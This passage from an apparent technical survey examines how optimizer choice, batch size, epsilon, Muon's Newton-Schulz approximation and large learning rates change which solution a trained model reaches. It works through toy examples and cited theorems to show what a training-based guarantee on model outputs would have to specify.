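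The result is more sensitive to the loss. Soudry and colleagues describe follow-up work showing that losses with heavier, polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin direction, even under gradient descent. Changing the loss can therefore invalidate such a guarantee as thoroughly as changing the optimizer.

For Adam, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that the margin measured by the largest weight tends to its maximum. Their assumptions are:

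- The data are linearly separable, and each step uses all of them (Adam on single examples can behave differently).
- The learning rate never increases and shrinks to zero, but its sum over all steps is infinite.
- β₁ is no larger than β₂, as in the default settings.
- No entry of the initial gradient is zero.
- The constant ε is zero.

The theorem concerns the margin, so if several weight directions tie for the largest margin, it does not determine which of them Adam approaches, or whether Adam converges to one. This matters for safety because models with tied directions may produce different outputs on a new input.

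Setting ε to zero reverses the conclusion. Gradients shrink towards zero as the loss does, so they eventually fall far below any fixed positive ε. Adam then divides every entry by nearly the same number, which makes it gradient descent with momentum, and earlier work proved that its limit is the Euclidean max-margin direction. Zhang, Zou and Cao reply that engineers seldom train for long enough for the gradients to become that small, since ε is usually about 10⁻⁸.

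Fan and colleagues observed both phases in an experiment with five classes of 50 synthetic points each. With ε between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, the weights first moved towards the largest-entry solution, then began to turn towards the Euclidean one after about 10,000 steps. They turned earlier when ε was larger. The theorem without ε is probably more relevant to a guarantee about a deployed model, although the theorem with ε describes the real algorithm more faithfully in the limit.

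The main theorems in the same paper cover classification into any number of classes with the cross-entropy loss. The weights then form a matrix with one row per class, so the spectral norm can differ from Euclidean length, which it equals when there is only one row. On separable data, sign descent, spectral descent and steepest descent in a family of other norms each reach the maximum margin in their own norm. Adam without ε reaches the same largest-entry margin as sign descent. The published version, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, adds momentum and so includes Muon. Its results are for Muon with orth computed exactly. Wu and colleagues prove that Muon with the usual approximation of orth and a positive stabilizing constant ends up at gradient descent's solution instead.

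Gradient descent has a proven rate of 1/log t for closing the gap to the maximum margin. With learning rates that decay like 1/√t, sign descent and spectral descent close it at about log t/√t. The best proven rate for Adam is about log t/t^(1/3), though Fan and colleagues suspect that their method of proof partly explains the difference from sign descent. The choice of norm doesn't account for all of the differences between these rates. Gradient descent is slow because its steps shrink with the gradient, and a version that rescales every step to a fixed length before applying the learning rate also converges at about 1/√t.

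### What changes for neural networks

A neural network's score is not linear in its weights, so a step along W* no longer raises every training score at a known rate. Gronich and Vardi prove part of the result for smooth homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by α multiplies its output by α^L for some fixed L. For a plain network with no bias terms and the common activation max(0, z), L is the number of weight layers. That activation has a kink at zero, so the theorem applies instead to smooth activations such as max(0, z)², which make L larger.

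As in the linear case, only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class, and the problem of finding the largest margin becomes

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

The norm is Euclidean for gradient descent with momentum, the largest absolute entry for Adam, and the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices for Muon. By the theorem, the limiting direction of the weights is the direction of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of this problem. At such a point, to first order, no small change to the weights can reduce the norm without pushing some training score below 1.

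In a linear model, only the best solution meets this condition. In a network, much worse solutions can meet it too. Consider a model with two weights,

f(x; a, b) = a³x₁ + b³x₂

trained on the single input (2, 1) with label +1. It is smooth and homogeneous with L = 3. The Euclidean problem has a KKT point along (1, 0), where the margin is 2, and another along (0, 1), where the margin is only 1. Both are local optima, so a small nudge away from either one makes the margin worse. Gradient descent in very small steps goes to the better one if it starts at (1, 1), and to the worse one if it starts at (1, 3), because with these cubes a weight grows faster the larger it already is. On the new input (1, −1), the two solutions predict opposite classes. The starting weights matter again, and a theorem that promises only a KKT point cannot tell us which class the model will predict.

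Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin on the training data. Earlier work proved that the direction converges under plain gradient descent for a broad class of homogeneous networks, but no such proof exists yet for Adam or Muon. The theorem also relies on the idealizations from the first section, such as infinitely small steps and Adam without ε, and it covers only two classes.

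The condition on the learning rate becomes stricter with depth. If the rate decays like t^(−p), p must be greater than 1 − 1/L and at most 1. For L = 3, p must be above 2/3, and for L = 50, it must be above 0.98. This is because the running averages in Muon and Adam must stay close to the current gradient, and in a deep network a small relative change in the weights can change the gradient a lot.

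One of their results covers the mixture of Muon and Adam that engineers use. The norm for this mixture is the larger of two quantities. The first is the largest entry among Adam's weights, and the second is the largest spectral norm among Muon's matrices, multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. An engineer who halves only Adam's learning rate therefore changes which margin training favours, while still using the same optimizers. A guarantee based on this theorem would have to specify the ratio of the learning rates.

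The theory was tested on networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 handwritten images until the loss reached 10⁻⁸, with ten random seeds per method. Gradient descent with rescaled steps achieved the largest Euclidean margin. Adam and sign descent with momentum achieved the largest margins when the weights were measured by their largest entry, and Muon did when they were measured by its spectral norm. For every method, the weights in the second half of training had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the final weights, which supports the assumption that their direction converges. The same ordering appeared with the ordinary activation max(0, z), although the conditions for extending the theorem to it did not seem to hold. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond the cases the proof covers. But the experiment measured margins on training images,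 and models with different margins may still give the same answers on most new images.

### What the theorems leave out

**Transformers.** Language models are transformers, which are not homogeneous. A transformer adds each layer's input back to its output, so some of the signal passes through many weight matrices and some through few. Doubling all the weights scales these contributions by different factors, which can change the predicted class, so it is not enough to study only the direction of the weights. Researchers have analysed gradient descent on certain non-homogeneous networks, but Gronich and Vardi list doing the same for other optimizers as an open problem.

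**Finite training.** Under the linear theorem for gradient descent, the starting weights eventually stop mattering, but this can take a very long time. In the worked example, suppose gradient descent starts from [[0, 1/3], [−1/3, 0]] instead of zero. These weights give A a score of 0 and B a score of −1. Training keeps them and adds a growing multiple of A, so when the score on A reaches s, the score on B is s/10 − 1. B therefore gets the class the theorem predicts only once s exceeds 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, that takes about 22,000 steps, although the loss falls below 0.001 after about 1,000. Doubling the starting weights raises the 22,000 steps to about 485 million.

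Average accuracy is a poor indicator of this. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the length of the last layer's weights grew from 20.3 to 27.5, while the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. Most predictions had evidently settled long before the weights stopped growing, but a safety guarantee may concern one of the few inputs whose predictions had not.

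The max-margin theorems assume that the weights grow forever, but engineers usually train with weight decay, which prevents this. The optimizer's norm can still affect the solution. According to Gronich and Vardi, Xie and Li proved that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of a different problem, minimizing the loss while no weight exceeds a fixed size. This constraint is a limit on the weights' largest-entry norm, which is Adam's norm.

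**Data that cannot be separated.** Pretraining text contains identical passages followed by different words, so no model can predict every token with certainty. We can imitate this by labeling the training matrix A +1 nine times and −1 once. The loss is then lowest when the score on A is log 9, or about 2.2, and the weights stop growing there. The three methods still end at multiples of A, I and J if they start from zero and their learning rates shrink enough for the weights to settle. Their scores on C are about −0.2, 1.1 and −1.1, so they disagree as before.

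But the starting weights now have a permanent effect. If gradient descent starts from [[0, 1/3], [−1/3, 0]] again, its score on B settles at about −0.8 and stays negative with further training.

With enough varied and contradictory examples, however, the loss of a linear model has a single finite minimizer. Every method that converges to the minimum then ends up with the same weights, so a guarantee proved for gradient descent would also hold for Adam and Muon. Pretraining data includes many contradictory examples, but a language model is not linear, and its loss may have many separate minima however much text it is trained on.

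## Do batch size and implementation details change the solution?

The previous section's theorems assume that optimizers compute each gradient from all the training data, that Adam has no ε, and that Muon orthogonalizes exactly. Engineers training large models instead use mini-batches, keep ε, and approximate the orthogonalization with a few matrix multiplications. On separable data, switching to mini-batches doesn't change gradient descent's solution, but Adam's can change with the batch size, and Muon's can change with any of these details.

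### SGD reaches the same solution at any batch size

Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that SGD approaches the Euclidean max-margin direction whatever the batch size. The assumptions, including a small enough fixed learning rate, are nearly those of Soudry and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent, and the result has the same form. After t steps on N training examples, the weights are

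w(t) = ŵ log(ηt/N) + ρ(t)

for almost every dataset, where ŵ is the max-margin solution and ρ(t) stays bounded. The batch size doesn't appear in the first term, which eventually dominates.

This works because SGD adds up its mini-batch gradients without transforming them. If the weights barely change during one pass through the data, the steps of that pass add up to the same movement as an equal number of gradient descent steps. Sampling noise pushes the weights off this path, but each example's gradient shrinks to zero as its score grows, so the noise fades and the total deviation stays bounded. With contradictory labels, individual gradients would never vanish, and SGD with a fixed learning rate would keep fluctuating around the minimizer.

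The largest learning rate the theorem covers depends on the batch size. If each batch is a fresh random sample, this limit is proportional to the batch size, so an engineer who cuts the batch from 256 examples to 32 may have to cut the learning rate eightfold to stay within it. In practice, each pass usually goes through every example exactly once. The proven limit is then much lower, because the proof covers any order of the examples, even one chosen by an adversary.

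### Adam's solution depends on the batch size

*Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with a batch size of one. The examples are processed in a fixed, repeating order, and ε is left out, as in the theorem for full-batch Adam.

With full batches, Adam comes close to sign descent. With one example per step, its running average of squares collects the squares of the individual examples' gradients. If β₂ is close to 1, the movement of weight k over one pass is roughly proportional to

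−Σᵢ gᵢₖ / √(Σᵢ gᵢₖ²)

where gᵢₖ is the gradient that example i gives weight k. Suppose there are two examples. One weight gets gradients of 3 and −1 from them, and another weight gets 1 and 1. Both sums are 2, so full-batch Adam moves the two weights equally far. With one example at a time, the ratios are 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, so the second weight moves more than twice as far as the first. Small batches make Adam cautious about weights on which the examples disagree.

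For one class of data this reverses Adam's bias completely. Baek and colleagues consider examples in which all entries have the same absolute value, such as these four, all with label +1:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4).

When Adam processes one example at a time, its denominator is the same for every weight, because each example gives every weight a gradient of the same size. Dividing by it changes the length of the step but not its direction. When the weights are zero, the four examples together push them in the proportions 10, 2, 4 and −8. One-at-a-time Adam moves the weights roughly in these proportions, while full-batch Adam moves all four by the same amount, the first three up and the last down.

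On such data, Baek and colleagues prove that Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction when it processes one example at a time, whereas full-batch Adam maximizes the largest-entry margin. The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero, that β₁ ≤ β₂, and that the learning rate decays like t^(−a) with 2/3 < a ≤ 1.

For the four examples above, the Euclidean solution is (19, 13, 11, 5)/48. Several solutions tie for the largest-entry margin, but in all of them the first two weights are both 1/3. The new input (3, −4, 0, 0) scores about 0.10 under the Euclidean solution and −0.33 under every largest-entry solution. The two models therefore put it in opposite classes, although both were trained with Adam on the same data.

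Most data has no such structure, so the same paper also reports an experiment with ten points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in 50 dimensions. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, full-batch Adam converged to the largest-entry solution. Adam with a batch size of one converged to a different direction, closer to the Euclidean solution but not equal to it. Cycling through the points, reshuffling them on every pass and drawing them at random gave similar results. As the batch size increased from 1 to 2, 5 and 10, the final direction came closer to the largest-entry solution.

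Baek and colleagues can predict the direction Adam finds with a batch size of one if β₂ is close to 1. This direction maximizes a margin in a data-dependent norm, in which weights count for more on coordinates where the support vectors have large entries. The norm depends on how much each support vector contributes to the solution, which in turn depends on the norm, so they guess the contributions, solve for the weights, and repeat with the new contributions. On the Gaussian data, the procedure converged within 20 rounds to the direction that Adam found, although nobody has proved that it always converges.

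The predicted solution sometimes matches that of full-batch Adam. On four examples that each had one large entry and three entries of 0.1, one-at-a-time Adam kept the largest-entry solution. The prediction also does not hold for every β₂. On the Gaussian data, lowering β₂ to 0.5 or 0.1 moved the final direction away from the predicted one, whereas changing β₁ had no visible effect while β₂ stayed at 0.95.

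We therefore can't infer much about Adam in ordinary use from a safety guarantee for full-batch Adam. Language-model training uses batches much larger than one example and much smaller than the dataset, and no theorem yet establishes where the solution lies between those two extremes.

### Momentum can restore the solution for sign descent and Muon

Sign descent has a worse problem with small batches. Suppose two examples, both labeled +1, have inputs (−1, 3) and (3, −1). Weights of (1, 1) classify both correctly, and gradient descent from zero finds that direction. Sign descent with one example per step moves the weights along (−1, 1) for the first example and along (1, −1) for the second. Starting from zero, the weights stay on the line through (−1, 1) and (1, −1), where the two examples always get opposite scores, so the model never classifies both correctly.

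Muon without momentum fails in the same way if the inputs are 2×2 diagonal matrices with these entries, because orth keeps only the signs of a diagonal matrix's entries. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) uses another counterexample and a matching positive result to show that normalized steepest descent without momentum is guaranteed to classify every separable dataset correctly only when it uses full batches. The paper also shows that with a batch size of one, the method can converge on some data to a fundamentally different kind of solution than it does with full batches.

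Momentum helps because it averages the gradients before the optimizer takes signs or orthogonalizes. In the two-example case, the average gradient at zero weights points along (1, 1), which has the correct signs. Li and colleagues prove that with momentum, sign descent and exact Muon come close to the maximum margin, each in its own norm, even with small batches. The remaining gap shrinks as the batch grows or as the momentum constant approaches 1. Adam also has momentum, but it squares the gradients before averaging them for the denominator, so individual examples still affect the denominator.

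How close to 1 the constant must be is less encouraging. Baek and colleagues prove a bound for Signum, which is sign descent with momentum β. If a pass consists of m batches, Signum comes within δ of the maximum largest-entry margin provided that

1 − β < δ / (2D m(m − 1))

where D is the largest sum of absolute entries in any training input and δ is at most half the maximum margin. With D = 1, δ = 0.01 and ten batches per pass, β has to exceed about 0.99994. With a thousand batches per pass, 1 − β has to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. In their Gaussian experiment β = 0.99 was enough even at ten batches per pass, so the bound is probably far too strict. But the experiment also showed that smaller batches need a β closer to 1. Muon's usual constant of 0.95 averages over roughly the last 20 steps, which is a tiny part of a pass through a large dataset.

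Li and colleagues also analyse a remedy that works exactly. At the start of each pass, the algorithm stores a copy W̃ of the weights and computes the full gradient there. It then replaces each mini-batch gradient with

∇L(W; B) − ∇L(W̃; B) + ∇L(W̃).

If the weights have changed little since the copy, the first two terms nearly cancel, leaving approximately the full gradient. The method recovers the full-batch solution at any batch size, with or without momentum, but its proven convergence rate is slower. It also assumes repeated passes over a fixed dataset, so it suits fine-tuning better than pretraining, where most of the text is used only once.

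### Muon with approximate orthogonalization

Computing orth exactly requires a singular value decomposition, which is slow for large matrices. Muon instead divides the accumulated gradient M by ‖M‖ + ε, where ‖M‖ is its Frobenius norm and ε is 10⁻⁷ by default. All singular values are then at most 1. Next it applies a polynomial to the matrix several times, a procedure called Newton-Schulz iteration. It needs only matrix multiplications, and it changes each singular value s separately. The usual polynomial is the quintic

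p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

and the usual number of iterations is five. A singular value of 0.01 becomes about 0.034, 0.118, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70, so a direction that was a hundred times too weak ends up near full strength.

An older choice is the cubic polynomial (3s − s³)/2. With enough iterations, it brings every positive singular value to exactly 1, but five iterations raise 0.01 only to about 0.08. The quintic is faster, but its values keep fluctuating between about 0.7 and 1.2 and never settle at 1.

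**Why the limit is gradient descent's.** The proof by Wu and colleagues that this version of Muon ends up at gradient descent's solution starts with a local linearization. As training drives the loss to zero, the gradient G shrinks until it is far smaller than ε. Dividing by ‖G‖ + ε is then almost the same as dividing by ε, and the resulting singular values are tiny. For tiny s, the terms s³ and s⁵ in the polynomial are negligible, so each iteration just multiplies s by 3.4445. Five iterations multiply every singular value by 3.4445⁵ ≈ 485, whether it is the largest or the smallest. Muon's step is therefore approximately

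−η · (485/ε) · G,

which is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of α = 485η/ε.

The approximation is never exact, so the second part of the proof must show that the accumulated errors don't change the direction. The actual update is W − αG + r, where the error r is at most a constant times ‖G‖². Along this path, the squared gradients have a finite sum, so the total error is finite too. For comparison, if gradients shrink like 1/t, their sum grows without limit, but the sum of 1/t² is about 1.64.

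The summable-perturbation lemma then compares Muon with a gradient descent run that starts from the same weights. With a suitable learning rate, a gradient descent step never moves two sets of weights further apart. Only the errors can separate the two runs, so the distance between them is at most the sum of the errors, which is finite. Both sets of weights grow without limit, roughly like log t, so the effect of a bounded distance on their direction shrinks to zero. Nacson and colleagues used a bounded distance in the same way for SGD. Wu and colleagues extend the result to the kinds of momentum that engineers use with Muon.

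The limit can differ if ε is zero or the number of iterations grows. In this table, "exact Muon's" means the solution with the largest margin in the spectral norm.

| Iterations per step | ε | Limit with the cubic | Limit with the quintic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed, positive | Gradient descent's | Gradient descent's |
| Fixed | Zero | Can be neither | Can be neither |
| Towards infinity | Zero | Exact Muon's | May not exist |
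| Towards infinity | Fixed, positive | Exact Muon's | Not analysed |
| Growing during training | Fixed, positive | Exact Muon's | Open question |
| Growing during training | Random, scaled to the gradient | Not analysed | Exact Muon's |

Muon sometimes reaches neither solution even with the previous section's diagonal training matrix, where the ratio of the two weights is 2 under gradient descent and 1 under exact Muon. With ε = 0 and any fixed number of cubic iterations, the ratio is strictly between 1 and 2. With five quintic iterations, it is between 0.56 and 0.75, so the feature that was weaker in the data gets the larger weight.

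For the quintic, the result also depends on whether the number of iterations is odd or even. With three or more iterations, the ratio is below 0.85 for odd numbers and above 1.18 for even numbers. A new input with diagonal entries 1 and −1 has a score equal to the first weight minus the second. A model trained with five iterations puts this input in class −1 and a model trained with six puts it in class +1, though few engineers would consider the extra iteration a change of optimizer.

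Restoring exact Muon's solution is possible but takes a lot of computation. With the cubic and a fixed ε, the proven schedule starts at four iterations per step and reaches 69 by the millionth step. The proven schedule for the quintic requires redrawing ε at random at every step, which no standard implementation does. DeepSeek's two-stage approximation doesn't match any row of the table.

### Would a real training run ever reach the limit?

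For the logistic loss without momentum, the theorem of Wu and colleagues requires a learning rate of at most

4ε / (R² u)

where R is the Frobenius norm of the largest training input and u is the largest factor by which the iterations can magnify a singular value. For five quintic iterations u is about 485. With R = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, the learning rate must be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The quintic never produces a singular value above 1.25 here, so in a million steps at that rate the weight matrix could move by only about 0.001 in spectral norm. With the usual momentum settings the condition is much stricter, and the learning rate must be below about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

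These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Wu and colleagues ran their single-example experiment with a learning rate of 0.05, far outside the conditions, and the weights still drifted towards gradient descent's solution over 500,000 steps. The weights turned towards that solution earlier when ε was larger. The strict condition on the learning rate therefore doesn't rule out the effect in ordinary training.

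The time this takes is a stronger reason for doubt. Suppose we train on the same single example with the exponential loss, a learning rate of 0.05, the default ε of 10⁻⁷ and no momentum. Muon takes steps of nearly constant size at first, so the loss falls quickly, and after about 200 steps the gradient is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. At that point the ratio of the two weights is about 0.7. From then on Muon behaves like gradient descent and adds to the weights in the ratio 2 to 1. But a tenfold increase in the number of steps now adds only about 2.3 to the score. By a rough calculation, raising the ratio of the weights to 1.5, halfway between exact Muon's solution and gradient descent's, would therefore take well over 10²⁵ steps.

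Gronich and Vardi leave ε out of Adam because in practice it is typically negligible throughout training, which is much the same reason Zhang, Zou and Cao leave it out.

The theorems with and without ε are both correct, but they describe different stages of training, and there are cases in between. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) studies a simplified Adam without running averages, in which ε shrinks exponentially during training. On separable data with an exponential loss, how fast ε shrinks determines which solution the algorithm approaches.

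In language-model pretraining, ε probably never comes to dominate Muon's updates, because the loss stays well above zero and the gradients of a whole matrix are unlikely to fall to 10⁻¹⁰. It is somewhat more likely to dominate in Adam, which applies ε to each weight separately, because some weights may have very small gradients while others don't.

But this doesn't justify the other idealization, that Muon computes orth exactly, because the error from using five iterations is present from the first step. If ε is negligible and the number of iterations is fixed, the second row of the table applies, and Muon can reach neither solution. So in a realistic run, Muon's direction probably differs from both theorems' predictions. It may still be closer to exact Muon's direction than to gradient descent's when the gradient's singular values differ by large factors, since five iterations remove most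 of that difference.

### What a guarantee has to specify

An optimizer-relative guarantee for SGD on separable data doesn't need to specify the batch size, provided that the learning rate stays within the limit for the smallest batch anyone will use. A guarantee for Adam has to specify both the batch size and β₂. Otherwise, an engineer who gets more processors and quadruples the batch size would take the training run outside the guarantee's scope without changing the optimizer's code.

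It also has to give the value of ε and its place in the formula. Kingma and Ba add ε after taking the square root, but some versions, including the one Baek and colleagues describe, add it before. An ε of 10⁻⁸ begins to dominate when gradients fall to about 10⁻⁸ if it is added after the root, or about 10⁻⁴ if it is added before.

For Muon, the guarantee has to be stated for a specific polynomial, number of iterations, batch size and momentum constant. No theorem discussed here covers all four. Li and colleagues allow mini-batches but assume exact orthogonalization. Wu and colleagues allow the orthogonalization to be approximate, but they assume full batches.

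Finally, the guarantee has to include a stopping point for training, given as a number of steps or a loss level. A Muon run can be near one solution after 200 steps and approach another in the limit, and a company deploys the weights it has when training stops.

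## Does a large learning rate change which solution is reached?

A large learning rate often changes which solution a neural network reaches. Several of the theorems so far describe gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, or require a learning rate below some limit. Engineers prefer larger rates because training is faster. A large learning rate makes some minimizers unstable, so training cannot settle at them even if it starts close by. This matters for a guarantee about behaviour only if the minimizers that remain stable behave differently on new data from the unstable ones, and sometimes they don't.

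### Why large steps make some minimizers unstable

Near a minimizer, the loss is roughly a parabola in every direction. Take a single weight x with loss ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa) xₜ

If a is below 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1 and x converges to the minimum. If a is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

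With many weights, the loss has a separate curvature along each eigenvector of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Gradient descent with learning rate η diverges on a quadratic loss if the largest curvature, called the sharpness, exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a loss whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8 at every step, so it shrinks. A rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, so the run diverges even though it makes steady progress in the flat direction.

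Standard (Polyak) momentum with constant β raises the limit from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 3.8/η for the common choice of β = 0.9.

### The edge of stability

A learning rate that is stable at the sharpness measured early in training may become unstable later, because the sharpness changes. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR10 images by full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout. After a brief dip, the sharpness kept rising, which they call progressive sharpening. For a larger image network under gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below about 0.0009 to remain stable along the same path, and they consider rates that small completely unreasonable for standard networks on this dataset.

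At a learning rate of 0.01, the small network's sharpness reached the limit of 2/η = 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss still kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, a behavior called the edge of stability. When the experimenters cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during such a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit, so the learning rate had evidently been holding it down.

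A loss with two weights shows why training survives:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − αy

This is a valley whose floor lies along x = 0 and slopes downwards as the valley gets narrower. The curvature across the valley is y, and α > 0 is the slope of the floor. Gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηyₜ) xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − xₜ²/2)

While x is tiny, y rises by ηα at each step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y exceeds 2/η, x flips sign at every step and grows. When x² passes 2α, the second equation makes y fall until y is below 2/η and x shrinks again. The cycle then restarts.

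Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derive nearly the same equations for a general loss. They expand the loss to third order, because a purely quadratic approximation has constant curvature and so cannot capture the correction. Their conclusion is that gradient descent at the edge of stability closely follows the path of a different procedure, which minimizes the loss subject to the constraint

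sharpness ≤ 2/η.

The proof assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time and that sharpness would keep rising along the constrained path if the constraint were removed. Damian and colleagues repeated the experiments of Cohen and colleagues and found that the equations predicted the loss and sharpness well.

### Flatter solutions that behave the same

Consider a model f(x) = abx with two weights, trained on the input 1 with answer 1. Its loss is

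L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Every point with ab = 1 is a minimizer. The Hessian there has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), so its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. One eigenvalue is therefore zero and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries, so the sharpness is a² + b².

At the point (3, 1/3) the sharpness is about 9.1. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so this minimizer is stable. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, and only minimizers with a between about 0.52 and 1.93 are stable. The flattest minimizer is (1, 1), with a sharpness of 2, so no minimizer is stable once η exceeds 1.

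If gradient descent starts nearby at (3, 0.35) with η = 0.25, the limit of 8 rules out the closest minimizers. The product ab oscillates around 1, with swings that grow and then shrink, and the weights settle near (2.56, 0.39), where the sharpness is about 6.7. This is well below 8, consistent with the remark in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) that matrix factorization problems often end further below the limit than neural networks do. With η = 0.5 and the same start, the weights diverge within a few steps, so a high learning rate can exclude a minimizer without leading to another.

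All these minimizers compute f(x) = x, so any guarantee about the model's outputs holds equally at (2.56, 0.39) and (3, 1/3), and the learning rate doesn't affect it. The learning rate could matter to a guarantee that must still hold after small changes to the weights, such as rounding them to save memory. Adding 0.1 to b changes the product by 0.3 at (3, 1/3) but only by 0.1 at (1, 1).

### Flatter solutions that behave differently

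A small change to the first section's toy model is enough to make the learning rate matter. Write the model as

f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂

and train it, as before, on the input (2, 1) with answer 15. This is a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own coefficient and each coefficient is a product of weights, here w₁² and w₂². If the coefficients are c₁ and c₂, the perfect fits are those with 2c₁ + c₂ = 15. With the loss ½(f(x) − 15)², the sharpness at a perfect fit is 4(4c₁ + c₂), which equals 60 + 8c₁. Relying on the first input therefore makes the solution sharper. The table shows where gradient descent ends if both weights start at 0.1.

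| Learning rate | Limit on sharpness | Final (c₁, c₂) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | None | (7.4, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 200 | (7.3, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 100 | About (5, 5) | A little over 5 |

If safety requires an output below 4 on the input (0, 1), a guarantee proved for gradient flow still holds at a learning rate of 0.01 but fails at 0.02. It fails from any starting point, because an output below 4 requires c₁ above 5.5, which means a sharpness above 104, and no perfect fit that sharp is stable at a learning rate above about 0.019. Lowering the rate after training has converged would not help, because the gradient is already zero by then. Adding momentum of 0.9 at the rate of 0.02 would raise the sharpness limit to 190 and make every perfect fit stable again.

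The effect can also help safety. If the safety requirement were an output above 4, training with a learning rate of 0.02 would meet it from almost any starting weights, provided training converged.

*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of model with one training example and any number of positive inputs. They prove that, among perfect fits, the one with the smallest weights uses only the largest input, while the flattest uses only the smallest input. Training with a small learning rate ends close to the first solution, and larger rates push it towards the second. In their setting, neither extreme gave the best predictions on new data.

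They also trained real networks with full-batch gradient descent at many learning rates η, starting from the same small initial weights and stopping at the same training loss. The basic setup was a network with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 images of handwritten digits or CIFAR10 photographs, and they repeated the experiment with convolutional networks and a vision transformer. In every case there was a critical learning rate of roughly 2 divided by the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches on the way to the chosen loss. The final sharpness and the size of the weights barely depended on the learning rate until it passed this critical value, after which the sharpness fell as 2/η and the weights grew.

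The effect on test error was less regular. On the digits with squared loss, test error was lowest at intermediate learning rates. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR10 with cross-entropy loss and absent on CIFAR10 with squared loss. Learning rates below the critical rate never gave the lowest test error.

Matveev and colleagues found that, below the critical rate, gradient descent's path could still differ noticeably from gradient flow's, even though both ended with similar sharpness and norm. Two networks with similar sharpness and norm may still give different outputs on particular inputs, so staying below the critical rate is weaker protection than it seems. The critical rate also depends on when training stops, because a run to a lower loss can pass through sharper regions. A learning rate below the critical rate for a short run may therefore be above it for a longer one.

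### How finite steps change the solution below the edge

A finite learning rate also matters in ways other than the edge of stability. In the model f(x) = abx, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but each finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the current error. In the run with η = 0.25 above, a² − b² fell from about 8.9 to 6.4, whereas gradient flow would have ended close to where the run started.

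*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies u² − v² in diagonal linear networks whose coefficients are products uv of two different weights. Under gradient flow, u² − v² stays constant, and its value determines the kind of solution. Training tends toward sparse solutions, which rely on few features, when the value is small, and toward solutions that use many features when it is large. A finite step shrinks u² − v² most for the features with the largest gradients. This correction, called the Gain, makes those features harder to use, and they are often the ones the sparse solution needs. A second correction, the Drift, has a sign that follows the gradient's. It builds up while the gradient keeps the same sign and can offset the Gain. At the edge of stability, the gradient changes sign at every step, so further Drift cancels out while the Gain keeps growing.

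Their worked example has three features and two equations,

√2 β₁ + β₃ = 3.1 and √2 β₂ + β₃ = 3.1.

A sparse solution is (0, 0, 3.1), and a denser one is about (2.19, 2.19, 0). With a learning rate of 0.3, gradient descent ended closer to the sparse solution. With 0.4, it reached the edge of stability and put more weight on the first two features. This fits the stability limits, because the sparse solution has a sharpness of at least 6.2, which is below the limit of 6.7 for a rate of 0.3 but above the limit of 5 for 0.4. At a rate of 0.4, any stable solution must have β₃ below about 1.05, so its output on the new input (0, 0, 1) is also below about 1.05, compared with 3.1 for the sparse solution.

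High learning rates do not always favour dense solutions. Sanyal and colleagues show that a well-aligned Drift can restore the sparse one. They also changed the update rule so that the Gain falls on features with small gradients. On a problem with 48 equations and 768 features, of which four mattered, the modified rule came much closer to the true solution than gradient descent or SGD, although all three operated at the edge of stability. Predicting which solution is reached requires the history of the gradients as well as the learning rate.

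### Which examples the network learns first

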